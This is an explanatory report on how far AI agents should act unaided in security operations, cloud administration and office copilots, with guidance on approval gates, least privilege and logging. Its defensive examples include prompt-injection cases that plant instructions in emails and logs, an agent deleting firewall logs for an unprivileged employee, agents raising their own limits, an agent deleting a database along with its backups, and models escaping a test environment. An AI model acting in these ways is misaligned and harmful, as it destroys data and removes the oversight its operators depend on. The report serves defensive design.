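# AI agents in security operations, cloud governance and enterprise copilots: which actions can be automated safely

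## What AI agents do in security operations, cloud governance and office work

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through software tools. While a chatbot can explain why an email looks suspicious, an agent with access to the mail system can also find the other copies, delete them and block the sender. Organisations now use agents to investigate security alerts, change the computing resources they rent from cloud providers, and work in their staff's email and documents. They must decide, for each job, which actions an agent may take without a person approving each one.

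*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agentic AI system as a language model combined with tools it can call, outside data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. A person sets the goal, such as minimising downtime on a server, and the conditions that start the agent, which then works without continuous supervision. A goal in ordinary words leaves much unspecified. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise uptime switches off security updates because they require restarts.

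### An alert in a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Suppose an accounts clerk opens an invoice attached to an email, and the word processor starts a small program that connects to an unfamiliar server. Monitoring software on the laptop records both events. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects these records, along with logs from firewalls, sign-in servers and business applications, and searches them for signs of attack by comparing them with a set of rules and a baseline of ordinary activity. A word processor launching a program matches one of the rules, so the SIEM raises an alert.

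A SIEM can analyse only the logs it receives. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that hold user accounts), which leaves a blind spot for events on the other two. An agent that investigates through the SIEM has the same blind spot.

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. Junior "tier 1" analysts triage alerts, which means deciding whether to close each one or pass it on. Tier 2 analysts investigate the serious alerts in depth, and tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for attackers whom no alert has revealed. For the alert on the clerk's laptop, the tier 1 analyst might check whether other machines contacted the same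 server, look the address up in a list of known malicious ones, and assess how much damage an intruder could do from that machine. If the program turns out to be an add-in that the IT department rolled out that morning, the analyst closes the alert. If not, the case moves up a tier and the team turns to containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account. The team then removes the intruder's software and restores the laptop.

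All of this work is prone to two kinds of error: false positives, in which the team or its software treats a harmless event as an attack, and false negatives, in which it treats an attack as harmless. Making a rule more sensitive tends to reduce false negatives and increase false positives. Too many false alarms also do harm, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns of "alert fatigue", in which tired analysts miss real incidents or respond to them late. The harm from an error depends partly on the stage at which it happens. A false positive at triage wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but one at containment takes away the clerk's laptop, perhaps on the day the accounts department pays its suppliers.

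SOC teams automated parts of the response long before they had language models. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform runs playbooks, which are sequences of steps that engineers write in advance for a particular kind of event. A playbook for this alert might cut the laptop off from the network and revoke the clerk's sign-in sessions whenever the server's address appears on the list of malicious addresses. It can run in seconds at any hour, which matters against attackers who automate their own work. But a badly configured SOAR can misclassify normal activity as an incident and isolate the machines involved, so the Centre considers these platforms usually unsuitable for an organisation without an established SIEM or experienced security team.

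An agent that receives the same alert follows no fixed sequence. It might first query the SIEM for other machines that contacted the server, find forty, all in the accounts department, then search the IT department's announcements and find the new add-in. This flexibility makes an agent useful in cases that no playbook covers, but also harder to test. An engineer can read every branch of a playbook before switching it on, whereas the same prompt can lead an agent to different actions on different runs, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies point out. In mixed designs, the model picks a playbook and the SOAR carries out its steps.

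### Permissions and deletion in the cloud

Cloud governance is the set of rules and controls over who may create, change or delete an organisation's cloud resources, and at what cost. A resource can be a virtual machine, a database, a network or a store of files. A person or a program can delete one by sending a request to the cloud provider, which checks whether the account making the request has the right permission. For example, a team might routinely ask an agent to delete the test copy of a new version of its web shop, which still costs money every day although testing finished last month.

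The team probably built the test copy using infrastructure as code. With this approach, as *Define security controls in templates and deploy them by using CI/CD practices* from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains, engineers define their resources and settings in templates and deploy them through the same automated pipelines that deliver their software. HashiCorp's Terraform tool works this way. According to the company's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform*, its workflow uses three commands. "Plan" compares the resources in the templates with those that exist, "apply" makes the changes needed to make them match, and "destroy" removes what "apply" created.

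The basic destroy command doesn't list what to delete. It removes every object that the current configuration manages, according to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*, and the current configuration depends on the working directory and workspace in which the command runs. The same command therefore deletes the test shop if an agent runs it in the test directory, and the shop that customers are using if the agent runs it in the production directory. Resources outside the project survive, as HashiCorp notes in a tutorial, but this doesn't protect the shop if all of it is inside the project.

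Terraform has safeguards against accidental deletion. A preview mode lists what a command would remove, and in a walkthrough by the software vendor Firefly the list has 35 objects, including a database. Before deleting anything, Terraform warns that "There is no undo" and requires someone to type "yes". A copy of the command reference on Mintlify lists an option that skips this prompt. An agent with access to the command line can add that option or type "yes" itself, so the prompt does not guarantee that a human makes the decision.

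Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has a comparable shortcut. Deleting a resource group, a container for related resources, also deletes everything in it. According to Microsoft's *Azure Resource Manager resource group and resource deletion*, Azure determines the order, deletes the resources one after another, and retries certain failed deletions for 15 minutes by default. The account needs only permission to delete resource groups, not permission over the machines and databases inside. This permission overrides the account's role even if an administrator has excluded database deletion from it. Microsoft calls the deletion of a group irreversible, but owners may be able to restore some recently deleted resources, in certain cases only if they configured that feature beforehand.

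The standard defence is least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its task requires. The housekeeping agent should be able to delete the test group but have no rights in production. This takes more care than it appears to, because under Azure's rules one broad permission can cancel several narrow exclusions. Microsoft also provides locks. A delete lock on a single resource blocks deletion of the entire group that contains it, but it protects the group only if the agent is not permitted to remove locks.

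### A copilot in staff mail and files

An enterprise copilot is an AI assistant that works with an organisation's mail, documents and business applications for staff. For example, a project manager returning from leave might ask one to summarise last week's messages about a supplier's contract and draft a reply. Microsoft 365 Copilot first searches the organisation's data for relevant material, adds what it finds to the manager's request, and sends the combined text to a language model. The model's answer then appears in the mail program.

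The search runs with the manager's own permissions. According to Microsoft, it can draw on documents, emails, chats, calendars, meetings and contacts, but only those the user has at least permission to view. For encrypted files, Microsoft also requires the user to have an explicit viewing right. Microsoft says in its description of the architecture that running inside the organisation's account does not give Copilot access to all the organisation's data.

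Inheriting access in this way stops a copilot from opening files that the manager could not open, but it doesn't fix permissions that were already too broad. If a colleague once shared a salary spreadsheet with the entire company, the manager has been able to read it ever since but most likely never knew it existed. A copilot searching for material on project budgets may well find it.

Some assistants hold their own permissions instead of borrowing the user's, so they may do things for users that the users aren't allowed to do themselves. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy". The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also describe an agent that can write anywhere in the file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee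 outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent had permission to delete those logs even though the employee didn't, and nobody checked whose request it was carrying out.

The project manager's copilot also reads what outsiders write, which exposes it to prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants text that an AI system reads and treats as instructions. Anyone who controls the supplier's mailbox could add a sentence asking whatever assistant reads the message to attach the manager's latest price comparison to its reply. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a language model enforces no boundary between instructions and data. It receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Programmers solved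 a similar-looking problem in databases by making the database keep commands and data apart, but language models have no such separation. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove the weakness.

Filters and training can make an attack less likely to succeed. For attacks that still succeed, David C advises designers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This question matters at least as much for SOC teams as for copilot owners, because attackers choose the file names, subject lines and web addresses that end up in the logs a security agent reads.

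### Analysing, recommending and acting

In each of these settings, a model can analyse, recommend or act. When it analyses, it gathers and explains information for a person. When it recommends, it proposes a specific step that a person accepts or rejects. When it acts, the step takes effect without a person approving it first. For example, a copilot can summarise a supplier's messages, draft a reply or send it, and a cloud agent can list idle resources, plan their deletion or delete them.

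The clerk's laptop shows how much depends on the degree. Assume one model throughout, with the same logs and the same rate of error.

| Degree | What the system does with the alert | If the model takes the harmless add-in for an attack | If the model takes a real attack for the add-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing | Explains the alert to an analyst | The analyst follows a wrong lead | The analyst reads a reassuring summary and may still check the logs |
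| Recommending | Proposes to isolate the laptop or close the alert | The clerk loses the laptop if the analyst agrees | The intruder stays if the analyst agrees |
| Acting | Isolates the laptop or closes the alert itself | The clerk loses the laptop at once | The intruder stays, and no analyst looks at the alert |

An agent that closes alerts without human review, as in the last cell of the table, is taking an action, even if its owners describe its work as analysis. Closing an alert is less obviously an action than disabling an account, and it changes nothing on the laptop, but it removes a person's chance to notice the intruder.

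Limiting an agent to recommendations gives less protection than the table suggests if analysts approve everything. An analyst who has accepted two hundred sound proposals in a row may not read the next one closely, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* lists both overreliance on AI and "oversight fatigue" among the risks. An agent assigned only to analyse can also still act if its tools allow it. If a copilot that summarises mail also has permission to send it, one sentence planted in a message could be enough to make it do so.

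### Deciding what needs approval

As a starting rule, the same guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre would have a person approve actions that have a high impact or change the state of a system, and would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Both halves are sensible, but they conflict for some actions. Isolating a laptop changes its state, which calls for a person's approval, but it is also narrow and easy to reverse, which allows an agent to do it alone. Waiting for approval is also risky, since the intruder may reach other machines while the alert is in a queue. The six agencies' joint guidance is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which make up a fairly small part of a SOC's work.

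A destructive operation removes or disables data, systems, access or records and may be impossible to undo in time, such as deleting the resource group of the live web shop. An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects, by a tested method, before serious harm follows. The time limit matters because reconnecting the shop's payment server may take only one click, but that does not recover the orders customers abandoned while it was offline. Disconnecting that server and disconnecting a clerk's laptop are technically identical actions, but they differ in blast radius, the set of systems, data and people that one wrong action can affect. The laptop's blast radius is one clerk and the work on one desk.

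An organisation can add an approval gate, which blocks an agent's action until a person approves it. It can also install a policy decision point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each requested action by fixed rules. For example, it could reject every deletion outside the test group, even if misleading text had caused the model to request one. Before letting the agent act at all, the organisation can run it in shadow mode, which records what the agent would do on live cases without carrying it out. A SOC might compare those records with its analysts' decisions for some weeks and conclude that the agent may isolate staff laptops by itself but needs a person's approval to isolate the payment server.

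## How the published architectures route an action from proposal to execution

Once an organisation has decided which actions an agent may take, it needs a way to enforce that decision. Government agencies and software vendors have published designs for doing this. The designs use different terms but place much the same checks between a model's proposal and the resulting change. Even a sensible design is not evidence that a system built from it works safely.

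Suppose an unknown program runs on an accounts clerk's laptop at 02:00 and may have copied the session that keeps the clerk signed in. At 02:10 someone signs in to the clerk's mailbox from a country where the company has no staff. The SOC's agent receives the alert and has to decide what to do about the laptop.

### Evidence and a proposal

The agent first queries the sign-in records and the laptop's process history to establish whether the program and the sign-in belong to the same attack. In their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies recommend dividing an agentic system into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. The agencies don't define these roles, but the names suggest an orchestrator that plans, a reader that collects evidence but can't change anything, and an actuator that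 carries out commands and doesn't need to read logs or mail.

This division keeps a sentence planted in a log from reaching the component that can isolate machines, but false information can still pass between components. If the attacker has named the program "approved IT update", the reader may report an approved update and the orchestrator may close the case. The agencies advise confirming critical facts against several sources, which here would include the IT department's record of updates.

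The orchestrator then turns the evidence into a proposal. A usable proposal names one action, one device, the reasons, a time limit and how to undo the action, for example "isolate laptop LT-0417 for four hours because of these two events". Software can check a request in fixed fields, but it can't reliably check one like "contain the accounts machines". The fields may still be wrong, because office networks reassign IP addresses. If a log entry identifies a machine only by its address, the agent can select a laptop that received that address an hour later, and every later stage then handles a correctly formatted request to isolate the wrong computer.

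### Identity and permission

The system that receives the proposal must identify the sender. The six agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, recorded in a registry of trusted agents, and they want the system to refuse any agent or key not in the registry. If the agent shared an account with the analysts, nobody could later tell which of them had isolated the laptop.

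*The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser's template for recording what security agents may do, recommends a separate identity for each workflow. An agent might be free to restart stuck services but need approval to isolate machines. If one identity held both sets of permissions, the looser set would apply to everything the agent did. A separate identity shows which key signed a request, but not whether misleading text influenced the model or whether a thief used the key. The agencies therefore also ask for fresh proof of identity before every privileged call.

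The request next reaches the policy decision point. Its rules might allow the isolation only if the company's asset register lists the device as a staff workstation and two independent detections agree. The agencies want this check at every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent receives broad access at start-up, and the system never checks again. An attacker compromises a scheduling component connected to the agent, uses the stored permission to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

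A policy decision point can fail in several ways. If the asset register lists the payment server as a workstation, the rules will let the agent disconnect it. If the agent also has a password for the security product's own console, it can bypass the check. The organisation must also decide whether to refuse or allow all requests when the policy software is down. Refusing them leaves the intruder connected, and allowing them removes the control. The agencies favour an agent that stops and passes uncertain cases to a person.

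### Why the rule belongs outside the prompt

The policy decision point receives a device name and a command, looks up the device in the asset register, and allows or refuses the command without reading any logs. An engineer could instead write "never isolate a server" in the agent's prompt. This takes a minute, and the model will usually comply, but nothing guarantees that it will give the rule more weight than the log entries it also reads. If an attacker gets the sentence "PAY-01 was reclassified as a workstation tonight" into a log, the model may conclude that the rule no longer applies to the payment server.

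In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AWS argues that fixed controls outside the model should determine which tools it can use, on what, and with which data. AWS calls this the most important architectural principle for agent security. It sells such controls, including a gateway that can inspect the individual parameters of a command, but the argument doesn't depend on the product. Writing for Microsoft, Mehta (2026) also argues against relying on prompts for control in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, and extends the argument to any control that the agent can inspect or influence. For example, an agent with permission to edit the asset register could relabel the payment server as a workstation and then isolate it without breaking the rules.

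AWS's claim that model manipulation cannot bypass these controls is too strong. Manipulation can't give the agent new permissions, but it can influence how the agent uses the ones it has. An attacker who learns what triggers an isolation could fake the trigger on five harmless laptops, and every isolation request would satisfy the rules.

AWS also expects that specialised AI agents might eventually replace some of the fixed rules, because agents could use context that the rules miss. Enforcement would then depend on a model again, which would bring back the weakness that the fixed rules were meant to avoid. The six agencies recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, but only alongside deny lists and hard constraints.

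### Approval, a brief credential and the command

If the rules require approval, the request waits for a person. The six agencies advise that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when approval is required. An agent that has mistaken the payment server for a laptop will probably also conclude that it doesn't need approval. But in its public-sector guidance, AWS expects a more independent agent to recognise when a case exceeds its authority or confidence, and to hand the case over with an explanation of what it tried and why it is uncertain. The two recommendations are compatible if the agent can ask for approval in additional cases but can't skip it where the rules require it.

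The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement among agents may be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because agents that run on the same model and read the same log are likely to make the same mistake.

The approval must apply to one specific action. AWS, in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, recommends multi-factor sign-in for approvers, cryptographically signed decisions and approvals that expire. Otherwise an analyst's approval for LT-0417 at 02:15 might still work at 04:00, or for another machine. An approval gate catches errors that a person can recognise from the evidence presented, provided someone is available to review it and doesn't approve every request out of habit.

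After an action is approved, the actuator still needs credentials to carry it out. The agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for privileged actions, limited to the resources, operations and time that the task requires. For the clerk's laptop, this could be a token that permits one command on one device for one minute. The token would be useless to an intruder who stole it the next day, while a permanent administrator password could let them disconnect every computer in the company. But some security products may offer only a general right to manage all devices. In that case, even a one-minute token would give software time to send many commands to devices across the company.

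The actuator finally sends the command to the security software on the laptop, which blocks all network traffic except its own management connection. This step can go wrong even when all the others worked. If the laptop is switched off, the command may wait and take effect two days later, during a client meeting. An expiry time on the command prevents this. An agent that receives no answer may also try a harsher method, such as disabling the clerk's account. That attempt should count as a new request and go through every check again.

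### Checking, undoing and recording

A reply of "success" may show only that the security product accepted the command. The six agencies recommend independent monitoring that compares an agent's reports with the system's logs, so a separate component should confirm that the laptop has stopped communicating. It should also check whether the attack has stopped, because isolating the laptop doesn't end the copied session that the intruder is using from another country. Microsoft describes isolating the device and containing the user as complementary, since either one alone leaves gaps.

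Other automation can reverse a correct action. Some organisations run a script that regularly makes sure every current employee has an active account. Microsoft warns that such a script could reactivate an account that Microsoft's security software has just disabled during an attack.

To undo the isolation, someone reconnects the laptop through the management connection. An automatic release after a few hours restores the clerk's laptop if it was isolated by mistake and nobody noticed, but it also lets a real intruder back in if nobody has cleaned the machine by then. Other rollbacks can be destructive. For example, restoring a database from last night's copy erases this morning's orders. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, wants a person to approve system restorations and data rollbacks, so an undo function may need its own approval step.

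The log should record the evidence, the proposal, the rule that applied, the approver, the command and the result. The six agencies advise holding any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it. They also advise giving agents no write access to logs, so the policy decision point or another component outside the agent has to write the entries. AWS compares this to not letting employees edit their own audit logs.

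Protected logs can still be misleading. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker changes contracts and approves payments through a trusted procurement agent. The log entries look legitimate because they carry the agent's real identity, which delays detection. The agencies also acknowledge that logs of an agent's long chains of reasoning can become so large and repetitive that reviewers struggle to find anything useful.

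### Low-risk tasks and machine speed

The six agencies limit AI agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks even when all these controls are in place. Later in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*. It envisages AI that runs several response playbooks in parallel and "at machine speed" during concurrent incidents, while people keep oversight of high-impact decisions. Responding to several attacks at once is hardly a low-risk task, and the mail and sign-in records that a SOC agent reads are sensitive in the ordinary sense.

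The conflict is smaller than it first appears. Managers can approve a playbook before anyone uses it, so an AI system that only starts playbooks needs much less trust than one that composes its own response. The joint guidance also includes just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, which would be pointless if agents never took part in such actions.

In a July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats the two positions as stages, advising organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The statement was prompted by a test in which OpenAI's models left their intended testing environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The Directorate saw the incident as both a warning and a sign of how useful agents might become to defenders.

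The sensitivity of the data is harder to reconcile with the joint guidance. Narrow permissions and a tested release can make isolating a staff laptop a low-risk action, but no control makes the clerk's mail non-sensitive. An agent that may not read sign-in records can't investigate a suspicious sign-in. A SOC that uses agents for any triage has therefore probably departed from the guidance's literal wording, and its managers should make that choice knowingly.

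Parallel incidents also increase the risk. With a limit of five laptops per incident, the agent could disconnect a hundred laptops during twenty simultaneous incidents, even though each isolation is narrow, preapproved and reversible. The policy decision point needs a second limit across all incidents, beyond which further isolations wait for a person. With that limit, the two papers are reasonably compatible for staff laptops. Both papers already call for a person to approve disconnecting the payment server, because it is a high-impact action.

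### Three scales of autonomy

Several schemes grade agents by how independently they can act. Zeltser's has five levels, as does the one in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025). Both adapt the scale that the standards body SAE defined for driving automation. AWS sorts agentic systems into four "scopes". The table shows where isolating the clerk's laptop would fall in each scheme.

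| Scheme | What receives a level | A person approves each isolation | The agent isolates by itself | Grounds for more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeltser | One class of action in one workflow | L2 | L3, within set limits | A good record in that workflow |
| Mohsin and colleagues | A task | Level 2 | Level 3 | More trust, or less complexity and risk |
| AWS | A whole system | Scope 2 | Scope 3 or 4 | Demonstrated performance |

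Zeltser distinguishes reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and sets a level for each. Isolating a laptop counts as writing because the agent can reconnect it in the same system without a saved copy. In Zeltser's sample entry, an analyst at first approves every isolation, and the head of incident response approves any that involves a server or more than five workstations. If isolations are accurate for a quarter, the agent may then isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval when a detection has high confidence. Two false isolations in a quarter are the signal to require approval again. The permission also has an expiry date, after which the agent needs approval until the person accountable for it renews the permission.

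These values are invented examples, and a "quarter of accurate isolations" could mean three cases or three hundred. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as 63% after three isolations without an error, and about 1% after three hundred.

Mohsin and colleagues calculate the appropriate autonomy, A, from the complexity of the task (C), its risk (R) and the analysts' trust in the system (T), all on a scale from 0 to 1:

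A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is. If both weights are 0.5, and isolating the payment server has a complexity of 0.4 and the maximum risk of 1, a trust of 0.2 gives an autonomy of 0.44. This falls in Level 2, where a person approves critical actions. If trust rises to 0.9 while complexity and risk stay the same, autonomy rises to 0.93, which falls in Level 4, where analysts only audit actions afterwards.

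When trust equals 1, the formula gives full autonomy for any task, however dangerous. A system could also gain autonomy by producing better explanations while making just as many mistakes. The framework's verbal examples are more cautious than the formula. At Level 2, a SOAR platform prepares an isolation but waits for confirmation if it involves a critical server or a privileged account. At Level 3, the system isolates compromised machines by itself, and analysts review its work periodically. AWS avoids the formula's problem by holding that some limits should probably stay however well an agent performs, because certain actions have unacceptable consequences.

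The AWS scopes distinguish agency, which is what a system is able and permitted to do, from autonomy, which is how far it acts without a person. An agent with powerful tools that needs approval for every step has high agency and low autonomy. But agency and autonomy rise together across the four scopes, so an agent that can only isolate staff laptops but does so unprompted has no obvious place. It seems to fit Scope 4, where the agent starts the work itself in response to events, rather than Scope 3, where a person or a human-managed workflow starts the work. Yet AWS also gives automatic responses to defined security events as an example of Scope 3. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, proposes extending the scheme to several dimensions.

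Zeltser's scheme is the most practical of these for a SOC because a policy decision point can enforce a limit such as "five workstations, high-confidence detections only". But its levels describe only who checks an action and when, so an unreliable agent can operate at L3 if nobody examines its track record.

### What products do without approval

Microsoft Defender's "attack disruption" function can isolate a device, block an IP address or disable a user account without human approval when it detects an attack with high confidence. In June 2026 Microsoft still labelled device isolation and IP blocking as previews. According to Appel's *Configure automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender XDR*, attack disruption is on by default once an organisation meets the prerequisites. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023) also reported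 that it was on by default. Neither source shows whether the newer isolation feature is active in a particular organisation.

Microsoft describes Defender as using AI to correlate alerts and then start a ready-made playbook, so it may be closer to a fast SOAR platform than to an agent that chooses its own steps. In the company's main example, at the direct-selling firm QNET, two detections occurred at 09:23:20. The decision to isolate came 102 seconds later, the playbook started 14 seconds after that, and it finished in another 12 seconds. The isolation was time-limited and fully logged, and operators could end it early.

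Microsoft argues that waiting for a person might have given the attacker time to steal credentials. One success without a comparison can't show this, and according to Microsoft's timeline, the attacker's second program was already running when the attack was detected. Microsoft also claims that Defender isolates devices only above a threshold of 99% precision. If so, about one isolation in a hundred disconnects a harmless machine. The figure doesn't cover attacks that Defender misses, and Microsoft published it without the underlying counts.

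The identity Defender uses to disable accounts also differs from what the six agencies recommend. According to Microsoft, Defender by default carries out all such remediation actions as the LocalSystem account of the domain controller, the server that manages an organisation's user accounts. That account is very powerful, and because analysts' actions and automatic ones both run under it, an investigator can't tell from the account name alone whether an analyst or the automatic function disabled the clerk's account.

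Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for diagnosing and repairing cloud services, has more complicated defaults. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. By June 2026, Microsoft's *Run modes* described two settings. In "Review", the agent proposes a change and waits, and in "Autonomous", it makes the change and reports it afterwards. A new agent starts in Review, but an incident response plan or scheduled task can have its own setting, which overrides the agent's and starts in Autonomous. An administrator who creates a response plan without changing the default therefore allows the agent to repair production systems without approval, if the agent's account has the necessary permissions. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts.

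Those permissions matter more than the mode. Microsoft says the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, and its examples include creating a role assignment, which is how Azure grants permissions. The six agencies advise against letting agents change their own privileges. Microsoft gives the agent least-privilege access at first, so an organisation can follow this advice by never granting the agent the right to assign roles. In either mode, if the agent lacks a permission, it requests temporary access from a user. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, only administrators can approve a repair in Review mode. The agent then carries out the repair under its own identity or on behalf of a user.

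Even in Review mode, the "Approve" and "Deny" buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails and posts to Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat, based on its own reasoning and the response plan, though an organisation can add checks for these actions with separate Microsoft tools. An approval gate designed for servers therefore does not cover email, the action that matters most in an enterprise copilot because it cannot be undone once the recipient has read the message.

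AWS uses a calendar agent to illustrate the possible settings for an office assistant. The agent can suggest a meeting time, ask before sending the invitation, or book the meeting itself. In the most autonomous version, it learns from an automatic summary of a video call that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the meeting without being asked. Because these examples don't describe the default settings of any particular copilot, an employer has to check, for each connected application, whether sending, sharing and deleting require a person's approval.

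## Which operations should be withheld from an agent

An employer who knows which actions a product can hold for approval must still decide which ones should wait. The employer can withhold an operation through a ban or an approval gate. Under a ban, the agent's account lacks the permission and no approval can grant it, so anyone who wants the operation done must use another account. Under an approval gate, the agent can perform the operation only after approval.

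Official guidance mostly recommends human approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies want a person to review or approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and deleting critical records. They also advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but give no method for turning the classification into a decision.

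Reversibility and blast radius determine how much harm a wrong action does, and the strength of the evidence determines how often the agent will be wrong. The drawback of asking a person first is the harm or expense caused by the delay. Isolating a clerk's laptop on a false alert does little harm, while waiting can do a lot. Deleting last year's backups to save storage could ruin the company if the agent picked the wrong ones, while waiting until morning costs a few dollars.

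### When acting is better than waiting

These considerations fit into a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, given the evidence available. Let H be the harm of acting on a harmless case, and D the loss that delay adds when the attack is real. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)H, because it does harm only if the case is harmless. Waiting for a person has an expected cost of pD. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)H is less than pD, which rearranges to:

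p > H / (H + D)

This assumes that the reviewer decides correctly and that acting immediately prevents all the loss that delay would cause. If reviewers make mistakes, waiting for review is worth less, so the threshold should be lower. If the action wouldn't stop the attack, for example because an intruder already has a copied sign-in session, D is smaller and the threshold should be higher.

For illustration, suppose that 1% of alerts come from real attacks, and that the agent detects 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 alerts, 100 are real and the agent flags 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of the 293 flags, 95 are correct, so p is about 32%. About two in three flags are wrong, even with a 2% false alarm rate, because harmless alerts are so much more common. The costs in the table are also invented.

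| Action | H | D | Threshold for p | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a workstation | $200 | $20,000 | 1% | $135 | $6,500 |
| Isolate the payment server | $500,000 | $400,000 | 56% | $338,000 | $130,000 |

When p is 32%, the agent should isolate the workstation immediately and leave the decision about the payment server to a person. It should still isolate the workstation if only one alert in a thousand is real, because p would then be about 4.5%, well above the threshold.

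A second detector could change the result for the payment server. If it had the same error rates as the first, made its mistakes independently and also flagged the server, p would rise to about 96%. But if it read the same logs and repeated half of the first detector's false alarms, p would reach only about 48%, which is not enough. A SOC that relies on agreement between detectors therefore needs to measure how often they are wrong together.

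The formula also applies to housekeeping, with p as the probability that an operation is correct. Suppose that deleting an old backup tonight rather than tomorrow saves $5, and that deleting the wrong one costs $2 million. The agent should act alone only if it is wrong less than once in 400,000 deletions. To show this at 95% confidence, the organisation would need a record of about 1.2 million deletions without an error, which it will never have. People aren't that accurate either, so it makes sense to use storage that prevents both people and agents from deleting a backup before a fixed date.

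### Data, backups and encryption keys

Approval is a reasonable safeguard for ordinary data. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* recommends explicit approval for purging data and deleting identities, in line with the six agencies' advice on critical records. Suppose an agent requests approval to delete 3,000 copies of a fraudulent invoice from staff mailboxes, but its search also matches genuine invoices from the same supplier. An analyst who reads twenty of the messages will probably notice the mistake.

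Approval is weaker protection for backups and encryption keys. Backups make other deletions reversible, so an agent that can delete a database and its backups can cause a permanent loss. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent deleted both at the software company PocketOS. Deleting a key makes every file that depends on it unreadable, including the copies. An agent looking for unused keys might select one that nobody has needed for a year because it protects the annual archive. The approver would see an unused key and most likely approve the deletion.

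There is a strong case for barring agents from deleting backups or keys, although the agencies don't single these out for a ban. An approver often can't tell from the request that a deletion is a mistake, and the deletion can nearly always wait for an administrator. Offline backups add protection because an agent can't delete a copy it has no connection to. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, counts offline backups among the basic defences in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

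### Logs, detection and the agent's own permissions

The six agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and having a human review any request to delete them. In effect, an agent may request a deletion, but someone else has to carry it out. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave similar advice in November 2026, telling organisations to collect their logs on a separate platform that protects them from tampering, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

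An agent can also hide an attack by changing detection rules, even if it leaves the logs intact. Suppose a manager asks it to reduce false alarms from the accounts department, and it adds an exception for any program that the word processor starts. Alerts fall by half, but the next malicious invoice that launches a program through the word processor raises none. Closing one alert is already a consequential decision, and this exception suppresses every future alert of the same kind.

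The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that AI could help refine detection rules. It also advises generally that a person approve changes to a system's state, which would cover edits to those rules. A detection engineer could test a proposed rule against records of past attacks before approving it. Disabling security software is a better candidate for a ban than editing detection rules. CISA tells defenders to treat disabled security tools as a warning sign, and that sign loses its value if an agent routinely disables them.

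The agencies' clearest ban is on agents changing their own privileges. When agents delegate authority, the agencies also want expiry times and a record of who granted what. Suppose an agent may isolate five laptops per incident and encounters an incident with nine. It could raise its own limit to ten, or start a second agent with a fresh limit of five. Either step might be right in that incident, but a limit doesn't constrain an agent that can raise it. The same holds for the rules that determine when the agent needs approval.

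Letting an agent change its own permissions isn't much safer when a person approves each change. Security Boulevard warns of agents that start with narrow permissions and accumulate more because each seems necessary for the job. After a year of individually sensible approvals, the agent may hold most of an administrator's rights. The agent can still report that it lacks a permission, but a person should review everything it can already do and then make the change from a separate account.

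### Organisation-wide changes to identity or networks

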